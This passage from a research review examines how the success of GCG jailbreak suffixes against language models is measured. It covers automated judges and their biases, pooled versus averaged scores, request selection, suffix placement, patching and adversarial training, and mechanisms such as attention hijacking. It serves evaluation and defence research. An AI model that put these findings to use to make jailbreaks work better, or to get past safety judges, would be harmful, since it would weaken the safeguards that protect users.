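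The table shows seven of the judges. Bias is the judge's average score minus the labelers' average score, so a positive number means the judge overstates success. Average error ignores the direction of the mistake. The rank correlation compares how the judge and the labelers ordered the 17 jailbreaks by effectiveness, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

| Judge | What it looks for | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
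|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked about refusal | Whether the model refused | +0.35 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 Judge | How harmful the response is | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Harmful content in the text | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | Whether the response carries out the request | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
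| StrongREJECT, with a written rubric | Specific and convincing help | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned small model | Specific and convincing help | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

These numbers probably do not apply exactly to suffixes. The jailbreaks came from social media and earlier papers, and included translations into languages that the models handle badly. Such attacks may produce more worthless answers than suffixes do. The comparison also favors StrongREJECT somewhat, because its team designed it to measure how useful a response is to an attacker and then compared all the judges with human ratings of that usefulness. But HarmBench's classifier, which another group built, did almost as well.

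### Refusal phrases

String matching is the most lenient of these judges. Meade and colleagues print the 2023 study's list of just under 30 refusal phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot".

Matching responses against the list produces errors in both directions. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" matches nothing on the list and would count as a success. The list also includes the single words "illegal" and "unethical", the greeting "Hello!" and the name "OpenAI", so a complete set of instructions that contains the word "illegal" would count as a refusal.

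A response can also contain no refusal phrase and still be harmless. In one example, Meade and colleagues added a suffix optimized on Starling-7B-α to a request about how to steal from a shop. Starling-7B-β began its answer with "Sure, here's a guide", but then explained how to avoid theft, advising the reader to write a shopping list and stick to it. The printed part of the answer contains no refusal phrase.

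GCG is likely to produce such cases because it searches for suffixes that make the model begin by agreeing. Mazeika and colleagues criticize earlier studies for testing attacks with the same measure the attacks had optimized, since an attack can then score well without doing much harm. String matching is close to what GCG optimizes, though not identical, because refusals usually come at the start of an answer, and GCG tries to make the answer start with a phrase like "Sure, here is" instead.

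The averages that Souly and colleagues report make it possible to work out how often string matching counted a worthless response as a success. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the labelers rated above zero, and let $f$ be the share of the other responses that string matching counted as successes. String matching had an average error of 0.580 over all responses and 0.372 over those rated above zero, so

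$$0.580 = 0.372\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

Based on the errors of OpenAI's moderation tool on the same responses, $p$ is between about 0.18 and 0.26 and $f$ is about 0.63 to 0.65, so string matching counted nearly two-thirds of the worthless responses as successes. By the same calculation, HarmBench's classifier counted 4% to 6% of worthless responses as successes.

String matching also missed some real successes. The difference between its average error and its bias implies that it counted as refusals at least 5% of all responses that the labelers found somewhat useful. Errors in both directions help explain why its rank correlation was negative, meaning it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher.

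Most of the overstatement seems to come from counting every response that is not a refusal as a success, which a better list of phrases would not fix. When a language model judged whether each response was a refusal, the bias fell only from 0.48 to 0.35. A small part of the overstatement may come from the scale, because a judge limited to yes or no gives full credit whenever it answers yes, even if the response deserves only partial credit.

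### Response length

Mazeika and colleagues report that the number of tokens a model generates can change a string-matched rate by up to 30%. Earlier studies did not standardize this number, so the team considers comparisons between their rates effectively meaningless. For HarmBench, they set the length at 512 tokens in all tests and used a judge that depends less on length.

The effect likely occurs because a longer response has more room for a phrase on the list. A model might begin by agreeing, write two sentences and then add that the activity is illegal. String matching counts this response as a success if it is cut off before the warning and as a failure otherwise. With a judge that checks for harmful content, a short limit may instead lower the measured rate by cutting off the response before the harmful part.

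The transfer studies' limits on response length differ by a factor of eight. Meade and colleagues generated at most 64 tokens, about three or four sentences, while Wertheizer and colleagues allowed 256 and HarmBench 512. A limit of 64 tokens could cut off harmful content that comes late in an answer. This probably did not matter much for Llama 2, at least in the examples that Meade and colleagues print, where the model refuses in its first sentence.

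### Safety classifiers

Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier trained to recognize harmful text, because they considered string matching brittle. Llama Guard labels each response as harmful or harmless, so it should label the advice on avoiding theft as harmless, whereas string matching would count it as a successful jailbreak.

To check Llama Guard, the team labeled 256 responses to suffixes from the Vicuna models themselves, using HarmBench's criteria. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

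$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the two sets of labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.72, which is good but not close to perfect. If chance agreement were 50%, for example, this would mean that Llama Guard and the human labels agreed on 86% of responses. Kappa does not measure whether Llama Guard was usually too strict or too lenient when it disagreed with the human labels.

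Llama Guard's main weakness as a judge of jailbreaks is that the team did not use it to check whether a response addresses the request. They acknowledge that it will flag toxic language as harmful even in an irrelevant response. An insult in reply to a question about explosives would therefore count as a successful jailbreak.

Safety classifiers can also understate how often jailbreaks succeed. OpenAI's moderation tool was the only judge in the comparison by Souly and colleagues that did so substantially. Its average error was 0.76 on responses that the labelers rated above zero, so it missed most of the help those responses gave. Instructions for a crime can be written in calm, polite language, and a tool built to find hateful or violent text may not flag them. A low success rate from such a judge would be poor evidence that a model is safe.

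### Judges that compare the response with the request

Mazeika and colleagues proposed three tests that any judge of jailbreaks should pass before researchers rely on it. The judge has to classify these kinds of response correctly:

- responses that begin with a refusal but then do what the request asked;
- random harmless paragraphs;
- harmful responses to a different request.

Many of the judges in earlier studies did badly on these tests. String matching would fail all three. It would count the refusal followed by compliance as a failed jailbreak, and it would usually count the harmless paragraph and the unrelated harmful text as successes because they contain no refusal. A classifier that looks only for harmful content should recognize that the paragraph is harmless but would accept harmful text on the wrong subject.

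HarmBench's own classifier uses both the request and the response to classify whether the response carries out the requested behavior, which explains much of its close agreement with human labels. Its output is only yes or no, so a clumsy attempt can count as much as expert instructions. Its average error was 0.09 overall but 0.24 on the responses that the labelers rated above zero, so it is much better at rejecting worthless responses than at measuring how much help the others give.

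### Graded usefulness

StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues developed, gives partial credit. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling these ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

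A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that is neither specific nor convincing. Ratings of 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.5.

An average of these scores is not a success rate. In the invented example, suppose that the five helpful responses score 0.8 each, the ten other attempts score 0.2 each, and the rest score 0. The average over all 100 responses is 0.06, although only five would help. Thirty responses that score 0.2 each would give the same average, though none would be much use.

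An answer that attempts a harmful task may give little help with it. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had shown the beginning of what looked like instructions for a bomb, but the full answers contained no usable information about explosives. The team argues that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make a model less capable. They support this with two experiments in which rewriting prompts as jailbreaks made models worse at answering them.

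Suffixes may do less damage of this kind because the original request stays in plain English in front of the suffix, but they can still distort the answer. When Meade and colleagues optimized a suffix directly on Gemma-7B, the model answered a question about shoplifting in the style of Yoda and a question about fraud as an alphabetical list of vague tips. Both answers attempt the task but would be little help to a criminal. A judge that checks for attempts would probably count them as successes, while StrongREJECT should give them low scores.

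### Errors in automated judges

Replacing string matching with a language model does not remove the errors. Wertheizer and colleagues argue that rules and neural judges each fail when used alone on responses to adversarial attacks. Rules miss harmful answers with unexpected wording and can misclassify a refusal that quotes the request. Neural judges tend to miss harmful instructions inside a fictional story or an educational overview, and sometimes flag a safe answer because the topic is sensitive.

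The team therefore combined the two in a procedure that first rejects text that repeats itself, copies the suffix or is gibberish, all of which string matching could count as successes. It then applies rules for refusals and harmful content, and sends unclear cases to WildGuard, a classifier built to detect harmful responses to jailbreaks. This version of the procedure accepted none of 100 garbled responses, but its overall accuracy on the team's own benchmark was 83.6%, the best of the versions tested.

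Errors of that size matter most when the true rate is low. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have a measured rate of 2%. Differences of one or two points between resistant models are therefore hard to interpret without a manual check. Wertheizer and colleagues checked the apparent successes on their defended models by hand and rejected responses that sounded cooperative but contained nothing usable.

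Their procedure may also fail one of HarmBench's tests. The procedure counts a response as a success if the model gives enough harmful content and then refuses, but this rule does not cover a response that refuses first and then complies. Such a response would apparently count as a refusal, so the procedure could understate the attack's success rate on models that often respond this way.

### The same suffixes under two judges

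The most direct way to measure a judge's effect is to score the same attack with two judges. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for suffixes optimized directly on two small open models. One judge looked for refusal phrases, and the other, GPT-4o, decided whether the response was harmful or broke policy. The rates are averages over ten runs, on AdvBench and on a set of requests for harmful code.

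| Model and requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o | GPT-4o rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, code | 92.7% | 66.1% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, code | 80.6% | 63.4% | 79% |

The stricter judge lowered the rate by 17 to 31 points, or between a fifth and two-fifths of its value, so most of the measured success remained. Qwen was easier to attack than Llama under both judges, although the gap on the code requests shrank from 12 points to 3.

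These results are useful because the attack was GCG, which the StrongREJECT comparison did not include. But both models are very small, and a small model may be more likely to agree and then write something meaningless, so the gap between judges could be narrower on a more capable model. GPT-4o is also an imperfect standard, and the study does not compare its decisions with human labels.

Tan and colleagues also tested a variant of GCG that chooses tokens with some randomness. On Llama-3.2-1B, its best string-matched rate was 73.6%, compared with 68.7% for ordinary GCG, but the rate as judged by GPT-4o hardly changed. The increase is within the variation between runs, so it may be chance. If it is real, the variant led the model to avoid refusal phrases more often without giving harmful answers more often.

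String matching may not work at all on some newer models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning rarely contained the usual refusal phrases. The study therefore used only GPT-4o to judge this model's AdvBench responses, and it classified 4.0% of them as harmful. Without a meaningful string-matched rate, we cannot say how resistant GPT-OSS-20B would have looked by the standard of 2023.

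Meade and colleagues made a similar comparison for transfer. They scored suffixes from many source models with both Llama Guard and string matching, on the same 25 requests and across all their targets. With string matching, they reproduced the 2023 finding that suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

The GPT-3.5 result shows that the team could reproduce the earlier finding with the earlier judge, which makes it less likely that their suffixes were too weak. It does not show that GPT-3.5's answers were harmful, since string matching may have counted empty answers as successes. The GPT-4 result is more informative about the decline. Zou and colleagues had reported a considerable success rate on GPT-4 with the same kind of judge, so a stricter judge cannot explain why this team found so few successes.

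The strongest evidence comes from Llama 2 7B, on which both the team's repeat of the 2023 experiment and their AutoDAN prompts failed completely, although they worked well on other models. A stricter judge can't explain this failure, because the rate was zero even under string matching, the most lenient judge. String matching could have missed some successes by mistaking a warning for a refusal, but it is unlikely to have done so for every harmful answer from one model and hardly any from another.

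### Different targets under one judge

The choice of judge also can't easily explain large differences between models that the same judge scored in the same test. In the matrix of attacks by Wertheizer and colleagues, suffixes from every source model succeeded on 60% to 82% of requests to NeuralChat, an open model related to Mistral, but on no more than 1% of requests to Llama 3. The judge, requests and attack method were the same for both models. However, the rates do not separate the effect of the suffix from each model's willingness to answer without one.

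The same team writes that their judge gives rates similar to those from the original GCG paper's keyword matching, on models where they can compare the two. They use this to argue that Llama 3's low rate is real. The claim would also mean that changing the judge makes little difference on at least some models, but they give no figures alongside it.

That claim warrants caution because Wertheizer and colleagues measured a much lower rate on Vicuna-7B than HarmBench did, and the difference is unexplained. They used 500 steps and 20-token suffixes, as in 2023, so a shorter search is not an obvious explanation. Their judge remains a possible cause, which someone could test by scoring the same responses with a second judge.

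### How much of the decline a stricter judge could explain

In tests by Tan and colleagues, the rate under the stricter judge was 58% to 79% of the string-matched rate. If the same ratio held for the 2023 suffix from the Vicuna and Guanaco models, it would give a rough estimate for commercial models. That estimate could then be compared with the rates that Mazeika and colleagues measured with their classifier.

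Under a stricter judge, the 2023 rate of 47.4% on GPT-3.5 would fall to between 27% and 37%. HarmBench used a stricter judge and still reported rates of 45.6% and 55.8%, so there was no decline to attribute to the judge.

Changing the judge lowers the expected rate for GPT-4 from 29.1% to between 17% and 23%. HarmBench measured 14.0% on the June 2023 version, so the judge could account for about 6 to 12 points of the 15-point drop. For Claude 1, the rate fell from 37.6% to 11.0%, and the judge could account for 8 to 16 of those nearly 27 points. Claude 2's rate was already 1.8% in 2023, so changing the judge could make almost no difference.

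These estimates are rough because the ratios come from direct attacks on two small models, and HarmBench used different requests and source models. They also depend on the ratio being similar for every target, which is doubtful. A capable model that agrees to a request will often give a competent answer, so the true effect on GPT-4 may be smaller than estimated.

The judge could matter more in comparisons between 2023 models and the newest ones. In the agent test on GPT-5, an attack succeeded only if the model completed the attacker's task, a much harder standard than avoiding a list of phrases. Some of the gap between GPT-5's rate and the 2023 rates must come from this difference in standards, but nobody has scored GPT-5's responses both ways. The difference does not explain why GPT-5 did so much better than the larger Qwen models, which were judged by the same standard.

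## Which suffixes are tried and how the tries are combined

Researchers who try several suffixes on each request can report very different success rates from the same judged responses. They can average the suffixes' rates, report only the best suffix's rate, or pool the tries and count a request as answered if any suffix worked. The best-known rates from 2023 are pooled, while many later studies report averages, so part of the apparent decline in transfer may come from this difference in reporting.

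### Average, best and pooled scores

Suppose three suffixes succeed on 20%, 25% and 30% of requests. Their average is 25% and the best is 30%, but the pooled score also depends on whether they succeed on the same requests. If their successes are independent, so that a request that one suffix unlocks is no more likely to yield to another, the pooled score is

$$1 - (1 - 0.20)(1 - 0.25)(1 - 0.30) = 0.58.$$

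If the successes are nested, so that each suffix works on every request that a weaker one works on, the pooled score is only 30%. If no two suffixes ever work on the same request, it is 75%. For any set of suffixes with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_k$,

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; \text{pooled score} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big).$$

Adding a suffix can raise a pooled score but never lower it, whereas adding a weak one lowers an average score. A team that tests more suffixes will therefore tend to report a higher pooled score, even if its suffixes are no better.

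On GPT-4, the best single suffix that Zou and colleagues tested succeeded on 34.5% of requests, and the pooled score for all four was 46.9%. The other three suffixes added 12.4 points, or 48 of the 388 requests. If the suffixes had worked independently, the three with published rates (34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%) would have pooled to 65% on their own. Some overlap is expected because one of the four suffixes was the other three joined together, and some requests are probably easier to jailbreak than others.

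PaLM-2 behaved differently. Its three published success rates would combine to 63% if the strings worked independently, and the measured rate for those three plus a fourth string was 66.0%. Chance may explain why the strings overlapped so little, because if a success is partly luck, the next string will often succeed on different requests. Zou and colleagues set GPT and Claude models to give the same answer every time, but they left PaLM-2 at its default random setting because it gave more harmful answers that way.

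PaLM-2's rates for single suffixes are already pooled, since any of eight samples could count as the success. If every request had the same chance $q$ of success on each sample, the 36.1% for the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco would imply

$$1 - (1 - q)^8 = 0.361, \qquad q \approx 0.054.$$

About one response in 18 would then have been harmful. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because requests differ in difficulty. The suffix did have an effect, because eight samples of the request without it never produced a success.

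Other details of the 2023 scores are harder to determine. The better of the two suffixes from Vicuna may have differed between targets. For the open models, the paper describes the same chart bars as an average over the suffixes in one place and as the maximum in another. One of the researchers also reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and the model then answered nearly all of them. The published 86.6% excludes these extra tries, but they show how much a score can depend on when the attacker stops.

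### Means over three runs

Meade and colleagues usually reported the mean of three searches. On Llama 2 13B, only one search produced a gain, so the mean was a third of the best run's figure. When some searches fail and others succeed, averaging alone will make their figures look lower than those of 2023.

The way the runs are combined cannot explain the failures on Llama 2 7B. Without a suffix, that model answered none of the requests, so its ΔASR cannot be negative. A mean of zero therefore means that every run failed on every request, and the best and pooled scores are also zero.

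However, a test on 25 requests can miss a small effect. A suffix that works on 11% of requests would fail on all 25 requests in a random sample about 5% of the time. The team's repeat of the 2023 experiment is stronger evidence, because the best of three suffixes failed on all 388 requests. By the same reasoning, its true success rate on similar requests is probably below 1%. Another search might still have found a better suffix.

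### How much suffixes differ

Suffixes optimized with the same method on the same model can differ greatly in strength. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single AdvBench request. They tried every suffix on 741 requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and counted a response as a success only if StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge scored it at least 0.65 out of 1.

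Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, or about 15 of the 741, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Each was tested on the model it came from, so this spread describes universality. Transfer rates could vary more or less than this.

The average also differed between models. In a smaller experiment with ten training requests and three random seeds, single-request suffixes worked on an average of 11% of requests for Gemma 2, 2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found a similar gap between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 that did not depend only on which suffix was sampled for each request.

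Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute the differences between suffixes to attention, the mechanism that passes information from one token to another. Chat models place a few fixed marker tokens between the user's text and the answer. When the team blocked information from flowing from the suffix to these markers, previously successful jailbreaks consistently failed. When they copied the attention output at the markers from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

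A strong suffix dominates the information that reaches the markers and crowds out the harmful request, which may leave the model with less to refuse. Across 350 suffixes, this dominance correlated at 0.55 with the share of requests on which a suffix worked, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The team also cut the success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, by weakening the strongest 1% of the connections between the suffix and the markers, so dominance seems to be part of the cause.

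### Choosing among many suffixes

GCG normally keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, tested whether this is a good choice. In one experiment, they optimized a shared suffix on Llama 2 7B and tried it on 100 new requests. They then tried the other suffixes that had reached the lowest loss so far at some step of the search on the same requests.

The suffix with the lowest loss worked on 39% of the requests, and at least one of the 257 suffixes worked on 94%. On average, about 30 suffixes worked on each request in that 94%, so the average suffix succeeded on only about 11% of all requests. The same search on the same model could therefore be reported as a success rate of 11%, 39% or 94%. Many of the 257 suffixes probably came from early in the search and were weak, which would have lowered the average.

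Low loss is a useful but unreliable guide to whether a suffix will work. Liao and Sun found that some suffixes fail despite a low total loss because the loss on the first token is still high. The model then starts with a word like "Sorry" and refuses, even though the rest of the target sentence would have been likely after the target's first word.

AmpleGCG, the suffix generator that Liao and Sun trained on successful suffixes, reached 99% on GPT-3.5, but this score also pools many tries. So does the 22% that *SALSA* reports for a later version of the generator on GPT-4o. With 100 suffixes per request, a pooled score of 22% could reflect an average success rate per suffix anywhere from 0.22% to 22%.

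A low average success rate means that a suffix picked at random will probably fail, which matters for an attacker who gets only one try or has to choose a suffix without seeing how the target responds. An attacker who can try many suffixes and keep those that work may do much better than the average. For example, if 98 suffixes never work and two each work on half of all requests, the average is 1%, but an attacker who finds either of those two can succeed on half of all requests.

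*AnchorRep* reports a 2.5% success rate for Llama 3, or about 50 successes from roughly 20 suffixes tried on each of 100 requests. An attacker who tried all 20 suffixes on every request would get about 50 requests answered if each success was on a different request, but might get only three answered if the successes were concentrated on the same few. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is safe on nearly all requests or fails on half of them under persistent attack.

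An attacker has to test suffixes on some model to find the best one. Testing on an open model takes little effort, but a company can see every test query sent to its commercial model. The suffix that did best on a source model may also do badly on the target.

### A borrowed suffix on Vicuna

A low rate can also result from testing one suffix that someone else optimized. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) compared how different jailbreaks change a model's activations. In the paper's first version, adversarial suffixes succeeded on 11 of 352 requests to Vicuna 13B (3.13%).

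Ball and Panickssery (2024) summarized the work in a forum post, *Jailbreak steering generalization*, where a reader asked why the rate was about 3% when it was over 95% in the 2023 paper. The reader suspected a stricter judge, or answers that began with the target phrase and then turned into refusals. The reply was instead that the team had used existing GCG suffixes without optimizing them for the model or the request, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim". The team then ran the search themselves and revised the post and the paper.

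The final version, by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), reports both results, in percent of the 352 requests:

| Model | One existing suffix for all requests | New suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 3.1 | 85.5 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 36.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 23.9 | 58.8 |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 50.0 | 12.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.3 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.6 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.8 | – |

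Both columns use the same judging procedure, so a strict judge cannot explain the gap between 3.1% and 85.5%. A company could not have blocked the published string either, because Vicuna is an open model that researchers run themselves. But the new suffixes differ from the published one in two ways, since they were optimized on the target and each had to work on only one request. Testing a new shared suffix optimized on Vicuna 13B would have shown how much each difference contributed.

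The existing suffix did about 12 times as well on Vicuna 7B as on Vicuna 13B. A team that tested only the 13B model might have concluded that suffixes hardly work on Vicuna, the opposite of what it would have concluded from the 7B model. Optimizing new suffixes did not always help. On MPT-7B-Chat, the existing suffix did far better than the new ones, and the researchers considered even the 12.8% figure too high after reading the responses.

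The low rates on the Llama models are consistent with other transfer results, but they are weak evidence on their own. They come from one suffix, which also nearly failed on a model that the same attack can easily break.

### The choice of requests

Success rates also depend on which requests researchers test, and AdvBench is a poor sample of harmful requests because it is repetitive. For example, about 5% of the 520 requests in the version that Liao and Sun used mention bombs. If a suffix tends to work on all of these requests or none of them, they can change the overall success rate by up to five percentage points, and the benchmark provides less independent evidence than 520 unrelated requests would.

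Small samples make measured success rates much noisier. If a suffix works on 25% of requests in general, its measured rate has a standard error of almost nine points on 25 random requests, compared with about two points on 388. This noise inflates the best score among several suffixes. If three suffixes each have a true rate of 25% and succeed independently of one another, the best of them will score about 32% on average on 25 requests.

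Selecting hard requests can have an even larger effect. On 30 random AdvBench requests, Liao and Sun's standard GCG attack with one suffix per request succeeded 20% of the time on Llama 2 7B. Their later test set of 100 requests deliberately included 56 on which this form of the attack had already failed, even with every candidate suffix from the search. It succeeded 1% of the time on that set. The form with one shared suffix succeeded 23% of the time on the first set and 39% on the second. Choosing requests that one attack failed on lowers that attack's measured success rate, but it may hardly affect another's.

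Requests that a model answers even without a suffix distort rates in the opposite direction. ΔASR subtracts them from the total. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* instead leaves them out of its transfer comparison, so the remaining successes all come from requests that the target had refused. It also leaves out suffixes made for requests that the source model answered without any attack. The two measures give different numbers for the same responses because ΔASR divides by all requests, while the paper's measure divides only by those the target refused.

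### Where the tokens are placed

GCG strings are usually placed after the request by convention. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, optimized some strings to go after the request and others to go before it, then tested each in both positions. They used five open models and 100 random AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Their main transfer figure for each pair of models is a pooled score, the percentage of requests for which the string worked in either position. The figure in brackets is the increase, in percentage points, over the rate for the original position alone. For suffixes from Llama 2 tested on Vicuna, "73% (49%)" therefore means that 24% of requests were answered with the string after the request, and 73% with it in at least one of the two positions. The next table separates these rates for strings optimized as suffixes.

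| Suffixes from | Vicuna 7B, after request | Vicuna 7B, either position | Mistral 7B, after request | Mistral 7B, either position | Llama 2 7B, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 25% | 61% | 33% | 39% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 52% | 34% | 43% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19% | 63% | – | – | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 24% | 73% | 44% | 59% | – |
| Vicuna 7B | – | – | 34% | 44% | 0% |

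Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that testing only one position underestimates how well these attacks transfer. That is clearly true for Vicuna, where the second position added 36 to 49 points. We should expect some increase on any model that suffixes can break, because the attack got two tries instead of one.

It is less clear that the increase on Vicuna comes from the optimization. Strings made to go before the request succeeded on 48% to 54% of requests to Vicuna when placed there, whichever other model they were made on. Such similar rates suggest that Vicuna may be vulnerable to almost any nonsense before a request. The study reports no results for random strings or for the request alone, which would help test this. The rates for the usual position are also close to the 21.5% of ordinary requests that Vicuna 7B answered without any attack in HarmBench, so there may have been little transfer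 in that position.

Changing the suffix's position made almost no difference on Llama 2. None of the suffixes from other models worked in either position, and strings optimized to go before the request succeeded at most 1% of the time. For suffixes optimized on Llama 2, the second position raised the success rate only from 40% to 41%.

In the experiment, when a successful string came before the request, most of Llama 2's layers still attended more to the request than to the string. Drawing more attention than the request may therefore explain how suffixes work, but not how the same kind of string works elsewhere in the prompt.

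### Reporting that would allow comparison

Two studies would be much easier to compare if each published a table showing whether each suffix succeeded on each request. Readers could then calculate the average, best and pooled scores, and check how often different suffixes succeed on the same requests.

The grid would also solve the problem of unequal numbers of tries. Suppose a study tried $n$ suffixes on each of $R$ requests, and $s_j$ of them worked on request $j$. The expected pooled score for $k$ suffixes drawn at random is

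$$\text{pooled}(k) = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{j=1}^{R} \left[ 1 - \frac{\binom{n - s_j}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \right].$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ suffixes fail on the request. For example, if 5 of 20 suffixes work on a request, four chosen at random have a 72% chance of including at least one that works. A study with 20 suffixes could report its score for four so that it can be compared with a study that had only four.

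Researchers would also need to say how they obtained the suffixes, including how many searches they ran, which results they discarded, and whether they had seen the target model's responses before choosing. If they report the best suffix, they should choose it on one set of requests and measure it on another. They should also test the request alone, and the request with random strings of the same length in the same position, with as many tries as the attack gets. If a model's answers vary between samples, they should report the number of samples and the randomness setting with the success rate.

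The 2023 table gives the best and pooled scores but omits the weaker of the two Vicuna suffixes, so readers cannot calculate the mean that later studies would have reported.

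## Patched strings, filters or safety training

When a commercial chatbot refuses a request with a jailbreak suffix attached, there are three likely explanations. The provider may have blocked that string or trained the model to refuse it. A filter outside the model may have caught the request or the answer. Or the model may have become harder to steer away from refusing. The explanation matters because a model that is harder to steer should also resist suffixes that nobody has found yet, which we can't infer from a block on one string.

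Mazeika and colleagues similarly distinguish system-level from model-level defenses. A system-level defense adds something around the unchanged language model, such as a filter or a step that rewrites the user's text. A model-level defense changes how the model responds, for example through safety training or a system message. A provider can deal with known strings at either level, by putting a blocklist in front of the model or by adding the strings to the model's training data.

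The explanations predict different results in four kinds of test:

| Why the model resists | Published suffix | Fresh suffix from another model | Open weights, no filter | Attack adapted to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider blocked the exact string | Fails | Works as before | Works as before | Works |
| Provider trained the model on known suffixes | Fails | May fail if it resembles the training examples | Fails only if the training came before the release | May work after a longer search |
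| Filter on inputs or outputs | Fails if the filter recognizes nonsense or harmful answers | Fails for the same reason | Works | Works if it also gets past the filter |
| Model is harder to push away from refusing | Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails | Harder to find, but may exist |

The table has separate rows for blocking a string and training on it because a model may generalize from its training examples, while a blocklist stops only the strings on it and perhaps close copies.

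Published suffixes are the least useful test for telling these explanations apart, since they should fail under all of them. They can also fail when there is no defense. For example, a borrowed suffix worked on only 3.1% of requests to the open model Vicuna 13B.

### Weights that cannot change after release

Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models because hidden patches or filters could have affected the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A company cannot alter copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and researchers who run a copy themselves decide whether to add a filter. Llama 2 and Gemma resisted nearly all transferred suffixes under these conditions, so neither a later patch nor a filter can explain their resistance.

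Meta probably did not train Llama 2 on adversarial suffixes, because the model was available before the suffixes became public. The 2023 paper that introduced GCG already includes attacks on Llama 2. Google released Gemma in 2024, when the method was well known, and could have used suffixes in its safety training. Llama 2 is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to resist strings its developers had probably never seen.

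Meta's human testers are also unlikely to have written such suffixes, which Meade and colleagues point out are usually so unnatural that people would struggle to find them by hand. If the testers mostly wrote readable attacks, some of the resistance that Llama 2 learned from its safety training must have carried over to nonsense suffixes. No experiment has shown which part of the training was responsible.

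### Patches on commercial models

Providers seem to patch well-known jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) write that they expected public prompts to work less well when copied word for word, because providers patch exact attacks that circulate widely. They therefore took the underlying techniques from public sources and wrote new prompts around them. The team works with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of commercial models, so this is the judgment of experienced testers, but the report does not test it by comparing the original prompts with the rewritten ones.

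The clearest sign of such a patch in the transfer studies is that readable templates almost stopped working on GPT-3.5 between the June and November 2023 snapshots. Zou and colleagues published their suffixes in July, between the two. If OpenAI had responded by making GPT-3.5 resistant to suffixes in general, new suffixes should have worked less often on the November version, but Mazeika and colleagues found that they worked slightly more often. Mazeika's team tested its own suffixes, so OpenAI may still have blocked the published strings.

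Blocking exact strings can explain very little of the low transfer rates in later studies, because most of those studies searched for new suffixes. The suffixes that failed on GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-5 were new, so no blocklist could have contained them. Training on known suffixes is harder to rule out as a cause, because it might also protect a model from new ones. Two experiments on open models tested how far that protection extends.

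### Adversarial training in HarmBench

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and teach it to withstand the attacks. An earlier team used a fixed set of harmful prompts and reported negative results. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept updating the attacks as the model changed, a method they call R2D2.

The main obstacle was time, since GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model. The team therefore kept a pool of 180 test cases, each with its own suffix, and improved the suffixes gradually instead of starting over each time. At each of 500 training steps, they drew eight cases, ran five steps of GCG on them against the current model, and updated the model. On average, each place in the pool came up about 22 times and got about 110 GCG steps in total. Every 50 training steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes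 varied.

Let $x$ be a request with its suffix, $t$ the compliant opening that GCG is trying to produce, and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ a fixed refusal. The training reduces two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x).$$

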